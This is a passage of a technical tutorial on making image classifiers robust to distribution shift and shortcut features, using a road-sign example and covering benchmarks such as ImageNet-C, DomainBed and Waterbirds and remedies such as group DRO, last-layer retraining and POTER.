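*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites a 2010 theorem that bounds a classifier's error under new conditions by the sum of its training error, a measure of how much the new conditions differ from the training conditions, and a term for how well any single classifier could handle both. Minimising the training error shrinks only the first term.

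Now suppose the builder tests her classifier on some borrowed rainy photographs, and it gets 80% of them right, compared with 97% of images without rain. On a test set with 5% rain, its accuracy is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 80, or 96.2%. In a place where 40% of the images show rain, the same classifier has an accuracy of 90.2%, so its error rate is about two and a half times as high.

A test set of 2,000 photographs, 5% of which show rain, also contains only 100 rainy ones, so the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. She would need about 1,500 rainy photographs to reduce the margin to 2 points.

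### How to check a classifier for shift

The first step is to record how each image was made, including the camera, place, date, time and weather. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* that lighting and sensors change over time, so a dataset may cover only the conditions present when its images were collected. The builder needs these records to know which conditions the dataset covers.

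She should then hold out whole cameras, sites or seasons, since a random split can put pictures of the same street in both the training and test sets. With photographs from only one camera and only dry weather, she can hold out whole towns now, but she needs new photographs to test other conditions.

Common corruptions are a cheap addition, since they need no new labels. ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Doing the same to 2,000 road-sign photographs would produce 150,000 test images. The standard score is the mean corruption error, which compares a classifier's error rates with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

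$$\text{mCE}=\operatorname{mean}_{c}\left(\frac{e_c}{a_c}\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the sum of the classifier's error rates at the five strengths of corruption $c$, and $a_c$ is the same sum for AlexNet. If a classifier's five error rates in fog add up to 170% and AlexNet's add up to 340%, the ratio for fog is 0.5. Researchers usually multiply the final average by 100, and a lower score is better.

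A network can have a good corruption score and still lose much of its accuracy on corrupted images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified 80.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 46.4% of corrupted ones. Its mean corruption error was 68, well below AlexNet's 100. But on a second score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images, it got 98. Corruption reduced its accuracy almost as much as it reduced AlexNet's, and most of its advantage came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

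The size of the drop can mislead too. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and they accept that a model which does badly on both then counts as robust. The builder should therefore report the accuracy itself, separately for each condition:

| Test photographs (invented figures) | Number | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, same camera, new towns | 2,000 | 97% | ±0.7 |
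| Rain, same camera | 1,500 | 80% | ±2.0 |
| Dry, second camera | 500 | 93% | ±2.2 |
| Dusk, same camera | 60 | 85% | ±9.0 |

Anyone who knows how often it rains where they drive can use this table to estimate accuracy roughly. The dusk result is little more than a guess. Conditions can also combine, and accuracy on a wet evening with the second camera may be lower than in any row.

### What the remedies need

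The remedies differ in practice mainly in what the builder must have before using them. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three of the five remedies below by the data available to each.

| Remedy | Needed from the new conditions | Needed besides |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Nothing | A good guess at how images will change |
| Domain generalisation | Nothing | Labelled images from several other conditions |
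| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Unlabelled images, before deployment | The labelled training images |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled images, as they arrive | Computing power during use |
| Large-scale pretraining | Nothing | A network that someone has trained on a huge collection |

The road-sign builder has photographs from only one set of conditions, so she cannot use most domain generalisation methods. Unsupervised adaptation is easier because it only requires her to record unlabelled images while driving in the rain.

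### Augmentation and other defences against corruption

Augmentation means training the network on altered copies of the photographs with their labels unchanged. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of it as removing features, because the more a builder varies brightness, for example, the less the network can rely on it. The simplest methods blur, crop or recolour images or add noise to them. Others combine several random alterations, blend two images together or change an image's frequency content.

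Wang and colleagues make augmentation one of three groups of methods against common corruptions. The second group, learning strategies, changes the training objective or procedure. One such strategy trains a network to copy a larger one, and another penalises unstable internal responses. The third group changes components of the network. The survey collected these published results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

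| Method | Group | What it does | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoHL | Learning strategy | Penalises abrupt variation in the first layer's output | 47.9 |
| PRIME | Augmentation | Draws on a deliberately varied set of transformations | 57.5 |
| BlurPool | Network component | Smooths feature maps before shrinking them | 58.1 |
| AdaBN | Network component | Recomputes normalisation statistics on new images | 64.9 |
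| GPS | Augmentation during use | Learns which altered copies of an image to average over | 67.3 |
| AutoAugment | Augmentation | Searches for the best combination of transformations | 72.7 |
| SuccessTTA | Augmentation during use | Predicts a series of corrections for each image | 73.5 |

The figures come from each method's own paper, and the papers use different training procedures, so small gaps in this table mean little. In the survey's own test, an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 scored 68.0, better than the last two rows. Some published gains are therefore no larger than the gain from a better ordinary training procedure.

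RoHL's lead is large enough to take seriously. The survey argues from such results that researchers have concentrated too much on augmentation, which can overfit to the corruptions used in training. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image during use is a poor choice for a car, because the survey finds that it slows the system down without clearly beating methods that act during training.

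Better accuracy on corrupted images does not make a classifier's confidence reliable. The large network VOLO-D5 had a mean corruption error of 42.9, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 2.3 times AlexNet's. A confidence threshold that works in clear weather may let through many more errors in fog.

### Adapting to images from the new conditions

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled images from the old conditions, the source, and unlabelled images from the new ones, the target. A common approach adds a second term to the training loss:

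$$L=L_{\text{class}}(\text{source})+\lambda\,d\big(\phi(\text{source}),\phi(\text{target})\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the labelled dry photographs. The second measures the distance between the dry and rainy images in feature space, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. CORAL, for instance, compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. Adversarial methods instead train a second network to distinguish dry features from rainy ones, while the main network learns to make that impossible. If they succeed, a final layer that works on dry features should also work on rainy ones.

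Matching the features of two sets of images can go wrong when label shift occurs at the same time. If stop signs make up 20% of the dry photographs and 5% of the rainy ones, matching the two sets exactly would give some rainy photographs of other signs the features of stop signs.

Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier while it is in use. The simplest version updates the statistics used in batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, both recorded during training. Suppose a feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 in dry weather, and a particular sign gives it a value of 3, which normalises to 1. Fog halves all the feature's values, so the same sign now gives 1.5, which normalises to −0.5 under the old statistics. Recomputing the average and standard deviation on foggy images gives 1 and 0.5, which brings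 the normalised value back to 1.

Wang and colleagues note that this needs a batch of images, since one image cannot supply representative statistics. Thirty consecutive frames from a car's camera may all show the same sign, so they are little better than a single image for estimating those statistics.

Other methods adjust the weights to make predictions on incoming images more confident. No labels are available to check those predictions, so the classifier can also become more confident in its mistakes.

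A few labels from the new conditions make more direct methods possible. IFMix, which Bakhshi Germi presents in his thesis, creates images partway between source and target. It takes one image of the same class from each, filters both, and blends them:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,F(x_{\text{source}})+\alpha\,F(x_{\text{target}})$$

The share $\alpha$ grows during training, so the blends gradually move towards the target. One network trains on blends made with a filter that keeps broad shapes, and a second trains on blends made with a filter that keeps edges and fine detail. The final answer is the average of the two networks' predictions, and an extra loss term trains them to make that average correct.

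| Benchmark | Shift | Best alternative | IFMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Shop images, webcam and DSLR photographs | 91.8% | 92.0% | 0.2 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images and photographs | 77.2% | 78.0% | 0.8 |
| VisDA-2017 | Simulated to real images | 90.1% | 91.8% | 1.7 |

These gains are over other adaptation methods, so they do not measure how much adaptation helps overall. Such methods typically improve on one another by small steps like these. The comparison also favours IFMix because it used labels for 5% of the target images, which the thesis says is its main difference from earlier methods. The labels alone might explain the whole gain. IFMix was also weak on some classes, which the averages do not show. On VisDA-2017, it classified only 61.8% of trucks correctly.

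### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Domain generalisation methods use labelled images from several sets of conditions, or domains, to train a network that is meant to work in a new one. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts them into four families. Alignment makes features from different domains alike. Meta-learning simulates the task during training by treating some training domains as if they were new. Augmentation widens the range of training images. Regularisation restricts what the network can learn, for example by requiring good results on the group where it performs worst.

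By 2020 researchers had published dozens of these methods, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Some did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so they might have used the test domain to do it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and ran eight specialised methods alongside ordinary empirical risk minimisation on the pooled images. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method on every test domain in seven datasets, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

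Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published result on four datasets. One was PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, on which it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and they did not rule out that some rival methods would gain from the same changes.

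Later work mostly strengthened this result. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed, using little computing power. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) attributes much of the erratic performance in DomainBed to differences in the complexity of the models that each method's tuning happened to produce.

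The two studies disagree about how to choose settings. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* recommends validating on whole held-out domains. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 67.0% when the validation images came from the training domains. But the gap shrinks to 0.8 points without one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. A builder can reasonably try both methods, as long as she measures the final accuracy on a domain she didn't use to choose the settings.

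Large-scale pretraining has since changed the comparison. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on five of the DomainBed datasets, starting from an open version of CLIP, a vision-language model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. They also split the test images by how closely CLIP matched each one to its class name before any further training.

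| Training after CLIP | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging the weights over training (MPA) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary, with images from the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Further training by the ordinary method made CLIP worse on new domains, because it overwrote useful features. CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the network close to its pretrained state. CORAL, which is designed to learn features that the training domains share, did no better than ordinary training. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that newer methods for labelling every pixel in an image are also designed to preserve what a network learned in pretraining, instead of extracting general features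 from the training images.

The 2020 finding still holds as a warning about weak baselines, but anyone who starts from a model like CLIP should not assume that ordinary fine-tuning is good enough. They should at least compare the fine-tuned model with the original model and with a model that uses averaged weights.

### Do pretrained networks generalise, or have they seen it all before?

Pretrained networks also do better on the corruption benchmarks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, BEiTv2-L, which had trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, scored 87.4% on clean images and 77.8% on corrupted ones, a loss of about 10 points compared with 34 for the ResNet-50. Network size does not explain all of this advantage. A smaller related network with 87 million weights had a lower mean corruption error (37.5) than the best network trained on the standard ImageNet alone (41.9), which had 218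 million weights.

But pretraining does not always help. One ResNet-like network with the same kind of pretraining scored 70.6, worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. A network of the same size, trained to copy a larger pretrained one, scored 52.8. The survey concludes that the gains from scale do not justify the computation required. That computation matters less to a builder who downloads a network someone else has already trained.

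Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Web-scale training sets contain sketches, foggy photographs and badly compressed images, so a test on sketches may not test the model on anything new. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images do, then retrained CLIP. Its performance did not fall significantly and remained far above that of comparable networks trained on ImageNet.

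*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that this removed close matches to particular sketches but left many other sketches in the training set. It used a classifier to separate natural photographs from drawings and other renditions, then trained CLIP on only 57 million natural photographs. That model did significantly worse on renditions, and the paper attributes the original CLIP's success on them to the renditions in its training data.

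The two findings are compatible because CLIP needed pretraining images in the same style as the test images, but not near-copies of them. Teterwak and colleagues add that having a similar image in the pretraining data predicts accuracy only weakly, while how well the model had learned to connect the image with its class name predicts it strongly.

Corruptions not found on the web are a harder test. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that models trained on web images have already been trained on the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, so it introduces six new, artificial ones. The best models now match or outperform the best human observers on these. This is good evidence that some pretrained models can handle unfamiliar distortions, though the evidence covers only 16 broad classes.

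For the road-sign builder, a network's earlier exposure to rain is an advantage, not cheating. The dispute matters to her when she needs to classify images of a kind that is rare on the web, such as those from an infrared camera. Li and colleagues report that pretrained vision-language models struggle with satellite images and with fine distinctions between similar classes. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) still lists shifts and noisy inputs among the weaknesses of large pretrained networks. Because road signs require fine distinctions, she should measure a pretrained network's accuracy on her own rainy photographs before relying on it.

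### Collecting images from the new conditions

The largest gains in these comparisons come from training on images from the conditions of use. On Terra Incognita, a DomainBed dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at different locations, the best method that Teterwak and colleagues tested reached 58.5% accuracy at new locations. Ordinary training that included images from those locations reached 92.4%.

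Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about cartoons, which they say would be easiest to classify by collecting and labeling a small set. Pictures taken in rain are just as easy to collect. The builder could photograph signs in different towns over several wet days, train on the pictures from some towns and test on the rest. She may have to wait until winter for snow. Until then, augmentation and a pretrained network are her best options, and she cannot say how accurate the classifier will be in snow.

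## Shortcuts and under-represented groups in the training data

The fourth claim on the road-sign builder's list was that only the sign itself separates the classes. She can check this one on the photographs she already has. Suppose 95% of her 2,000 stop signs stand in front of a hedge and 5% in front of a brick wall, and the proportions are reversed for her 2,000 no-entry signs. The background is then a shortcut, because it predicts the label in her photographs but not on roads in general. A classifier that uses only the background gets 3,800 of the 4,000 photographs (95%) right and all 200 exceptions wrong.

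### How ordinary training picks up a shortcut

Training lowers the average loss, and a network can remove about 71% of that loss by learning only the background. With these two classes, a network that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A network that has learned only the background does best by giving 0.95 to the class that usually appears with that background, which lowers the average loss to 0.20.

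An image classifier may rely on green leaves to identify a sign, even when the sign's shape would be enough, because the leaves are easier to detect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) call this preference for easy features simplicity bias.

Once the network has learned to rely on the background, each of the 200 exceptions has a loss of 3.00, and together they account for three quarters of the remaining loss. This should push the network towards using the sign itself, but a large network can also memorise the 200 photographs one by one, which leaves almost no loss to drive further learning.

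In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, a ResNet-18 had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the 800 training images. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 whose backgrounds did not match. On new images, it got 1.8% right in the group where it did worst.

A random test set hides this because it has the same backgrounds in the same proportions. If the builder holds back a tenth of her 4,000 photographs, she gets 380 typical ones and 20 exceptions. A classifier that is right on 99% of the typical photographs and 60% of the exceptions scores 97% overall. Even if she checked the 20 exceptions separately, the margin of error on that 60% would be about 21 points.

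Delzer and Bender also trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts. In 98% of the training images, the diagnosis could be predicted from the hospital alone. The network scored 99.0% on validation images with the same correlation but 55.3% on a test set without it, where guessing would get 50%.

### The Waterbirds test

Most research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They started from a collection of bird photographs that includes an outline of each bird, cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to say whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In training, 95% of waterbirds have an ocean or lake behind them and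 95% of landbirds have a forest. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list the group sizes:

| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so they contain enough images from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, and it classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its worst-group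 accuracy was 60.0%.

Waterbirds has two weaknesses as a guide to real projects. Some of its birds are mislabeled, which matters when the smallest group has 56 images. Its validation set is also balanced, which is rare in practice. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to keep the choice of settings stable, and they expect that choice to be harder and noisier with a skewed set.

### How to find a shortcut

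The builder can look for shortcuts in her own data in four steps.

1. Name candidate groups. A group is a class combined with some other property, such as "stop sign, hedge". Useful properties include background, town, date and anything else the files record. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the link between a class $y$ and a property $a$ as $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$. Hedges appear behind 95% of stop signs and 50% of the two classes together, so the ratio is 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no link, and she can compute it for every property before training anything.

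2. Measure accuracy in each group. This needs enough images of the rare combinations. With 100 photographs in a group and an accuracy near 60%, the margin of error is still about 10 points, so she should go out and photograph more stop signs against walls.

3. Swap the backgrounds. She can cut out signs, as the makers of Waterbirds did with birds, and paste each stop sign once onto a different hedge and once onto a wall. The first version is a control, since pasting alone may confuse the network. If accuracy is 97% on new hedges and 60% on walls, the background accounts for the 37 points between them. She can also mask the signs and keep the backgrounds. A classifier that still gets most of the labels right must be using something other than the sign.

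4. Search for clusters when she has no groups in mind. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, computes a heatmap for each image showing which parts contributed to the answer, then clusters the heatmaps. A cluster in which the heat lies on the hedge would reveal the shortcut.

The fourth step is much less reliable than the others. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy in nine settings and got no usable groups in four of them. Those four included both settings where the shortcut was a person's gender, which no single patch of the image shows. Where SpRAy did work, it often needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut would have found it.

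### Balancing the groups

The most direct remedy is to make the background useless during training. The builder can keep only 100 photographs from each of the four groups, or keep all 4,000 and weight them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\right],\qquad w_g=\frac{n}{m\,n_g}$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of image $i$, $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, and $m$ is the number of groups. Each exception gets a weight of 10 and each typical photograph a weight of 0.53, so an exception counts 19 times as much. Under these weights, a classifier that uses only the background has an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing.

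Giving under-represented groups more weight in the loss stops having an effect if the network memorises the training data, because ten times a loss of zero is still zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined weighting with training settings that prevent a perfect fit, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% with ordinary training to 88.0%.

### Optimising the worst group

Equal weights treat all groups as equally hard, which they may not be. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

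$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. It repeatedly multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta\,\text{loss}_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With a step size of 0.1, the group with the higher loss has 87% of the weight after ten updates.

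Group DRO barely helps with standard training settings. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, models trained with group DRO and with ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% at telling blond hair from dark. Both models had fitted the training images almost perfectly, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large weights in the network, by a factor of ten thousand for Waterbirds, so that neither method could fit every training example. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training's fell to 37.8% and 21.3%, because it kept average accuracy high while misclassifying more of the rare groups. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which makes group DRO fit small groups more closely, raised its worst-group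 accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

The groups don't have to match the shortcut exactly. In another CelebA run, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant properties, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. A builder who is unsure which of several properties is the shortcut can therefore include them all, provided the groups don't become too small.

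### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background has often learned to recognise the sign as well, but its final layer gives the background features too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features $\phi(x)$ fixed and fits a new $W$ and $b$ by minimising the usual average loss on a held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group. With 768 features and ten classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 7,690 parameters, so fitting them is quick.

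Earlier experiments had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) instead found no gain over ordinary training when the two sets had the same group balance, and large gains when the held-out set was better balanced. The builder therefore still needs images from the under-represented groups. The experiments did not support the paper's initial hypothesis that held-out images help because the network has not fitted them.

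### Inferring groups from early errors

If nobody has labelled the backgrounds, researchers can use the network's mistakes instead. A network that has learned only the background misclassifies exactly the 200 exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, collects the images it misclassifies, repeats them several times in the training set and trains a second network on the result. The first network's training has to stop early, because a network that has memorised the exceptions no longer misclassifies them.

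Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, applies the same idea to the last layer. It gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the labelled class, $\beta_{y_i}$ evens out the class sizes and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma=4$, an exception at 0.05 counts 37 times as much as a typical photograph at 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR works mainly because these weights balance the groups indirectly.

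### How the remedies compare

Jo and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies for many methods, mostly from the original papers, and added their own method, POTER. All the remedies in this table use some group labels, because even those that train without them use validation images with group labels to choose their settings.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
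| Ordinary training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| DFR, using training images | Training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| PDE (starts from a balanced subset, then adds data) | Training and validation | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GIC (predicts the groups, then balances them) | Validation | 86.3% | 89.4% |
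| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |

Every remedy is far better than ordinary training, but the differences between the best ones are too small to choose by, because results for the same method can vary more than that between papers. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 12 points below the figure in the table.

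Their own method, SCER, needs group labels for training. It averages the features of each group and compares the averages. The difference between stop signs at hedges and stop signs at walls gives a background direction, and the difference between stop signs and no-entry signs at hedges gives a sign direction. Under the assumptions of their theory, the usual worst-group error is

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac12 S-\tfrac12 C\right)$$

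where $S$ measures how strongly the classifier relies on the background direction, $C$ how strongly it relies on the sign direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $C$ is 3, reducing $S$ from 3 to 1 cuts the error from 50% to 16%. SCER adds a penalty on $S$ and a reward for $C$ to the worst-group loss, and it scored 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA.

Remedies can also lower worst-group accuracy where the shortcut is weak. On MetaShift, another set of photographs with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training already reached 82.6% worst-group accuracy. SCER raised it to 86.7%, but PDE lowered it to 78.1%.

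These benchmarks have more exceptions than many projects do. CelebA has 1,387 blond men in its training set. Delzer and Bender gave each method 800 training images with only 8 in each rare group, and the worst-group accuracies were much lower:

| Task and shortcut | No remedy | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square; background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
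| Smiling or not; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond or not; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer or not; hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |

RR-ClArC finds the direction in feature space that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises the network for reacting to it. It needs group labels to find that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. For example, if the generator turned a hedge into a wall but left the stop sign unchanged, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set, still labelled "stop".

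CFKD had the best accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine settings, and it needs no group labels. But the comparison favours CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, while DFR had only 32 images, all of which the network being corrected had already been trained on. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. In one version of the cancer task, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD.

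All these methods except CFKD were tuned on a validation set with two images per rare group, so accuracy on a rare group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one version of the squares task, Group DRO did better with imperfect group labels from SpRAy than with the true labels, which suggests that luck played a large part. Someone building a classifier with so few rare-group images would gain more from collecting fifty more of them than from trying another method.

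### Hard examples may be mislabelled

Methods that use high loss to find under-represented groups treat hard images as rare ones, but an image can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. If a network classifies signs only by their background, a stop sign by a hedge, mislabelled "no entry", gets exactly the same loss as a real no-entry sign by a hedge.

If 5% of the labels in the two classes are swapped at random, the network's predictions will differ from the labels of 190 mislabelled typical photographs and 190 correctly labelled exceptions. JTT would repeat all 380, so half the photographs it emphasised would have wrong labels. The other 10 exceptions are mislabelled, but their wrong labels agree with the background, so they don't show up as errors. With only 380 photographs to check, the builder should look at them herself, though someone with a million images can't.

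Jo and colleagues measured the damage by flipping a share of the training labels at random. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

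Group DRO is vulnerable to wrong labels even when the background of every image is known, because it still gives more weight to groups with high loss, and mislabelled images raise that loss. Wrong labels also put images in the wrong groups. Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds moves about 350 images of landbirds on land into the "waterbirds on land" group, which then has only about 50 correctly labelled images.

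KNN-RAD and END were designed to handle wrong labels. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, then retrains the last layer. END uses the network's uncertainty to pick images that are probably free of the shortcut. END is less accurate than the other methods on the original labels, but its accuracy hardly falls as label errors increase.

Labels from a weaker "teacher" model can also carry over its shortcuts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies strong pretrained networks trained on such labels. In its theory, the strong network's advantage over its teacher tends to shrink as the difference between the shares of rare images in their training data grows. The paper's remedy, the opposite of JTT's, is to retrain the strong network on the images where it is most confident. This gave consistent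 gains across ten pairs of models without any group labels. It suits a network whose features already separate the object from the background, because a network that relies mostly on the background will be most confident on typical images.

### When the wrong labels are all in the rare groups

Random flips spread the errors evenly, but real errors may be more common in some groups than in others. Someone labelling quickly may also rely on the background, and would then be most likely to mislabel images whose background is unusual for their class. Jo and colleagues tested this case by corrupting between 10% and 60% of the labels in the rare groups and leaving the other labels unchanged. On Waterbirds, the 60% level means only about 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set.

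| Share of rare-group labels wrong | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

KNN-RAD collapses on Waterbirds because it corrects labels by a vote among similar images, which relies on most of those images being labelled correctly. When 60% of the waterbirds on land carry the wrong label, the vote tends to change correct labels to wrong ones.

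POTER doesn't use losses to find the exceptions. It compares the training images with a small reference set of correctly labelled validation images, here all from the rare groups. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another:

1. A pretrained network turns every image into features. It needs no training on the task itself.
2. Within each labelled class, the method finds the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images, where the cost of a move is the squared distance between their features.
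3. The solution gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more.
4. Each image gets a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, and ordinary training then runs once with those weights.

If a landbird in a forest is mislabelled "waterbird", the weighting method compares it with real waterbirds in forests. It gets a low weight because it doesn't look much like them. A waterbird on a lake also gets a fairly low weight, because its background differs from theirs. On the original Waterbirds labels, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land, where 1 is neutral.

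Weighting images by their distance to the nearest reference images gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.7%, against 90.9% for optimal transport. With distance weighting, any number of training images can get a high weight from the same few references, whereas in optimal transport the images have to share those references.

The result is impressive, but it depends on clean reference images. The Waterbirds reference set has 599 images from the rare groups, while the training set has only 240. For a builder with 599 clean images from these groups, retraining the last layer on them is simpler and worth trying first. POTER needs fewer, however. With about 60 reference images and the original training labels, it still reached 89.8%, and with 30% of the reference labels flipped, it reached 82.5%. Jo and colleagues do not establish what happens when the reference set lacks a group entirely.

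### Training on a selected subset

Developers sometimes train on only part of their data to save time, and how they choose that part can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on ten image and text datasets, using five ways of scoring examples and several rules for choosing among them. One score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. In the road-sign example, a typical photograph scores 0.07 and an exception scores 1.34.

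Choosing easy examples therefore removes the exceptions. These are the worst-group accuracies after training on 40% of each dataset:

| Dataset | Random | Easiest by EL2N | Hardest by EL2N | Random, with balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% | 71.1% |

Choosing the hardest examples usually gave the best result among selection rules that don't use group labels, but it can fail badly, as it did on CelebA. It also helped only when the subset was large enough, above about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and about 40% on MetaShift.

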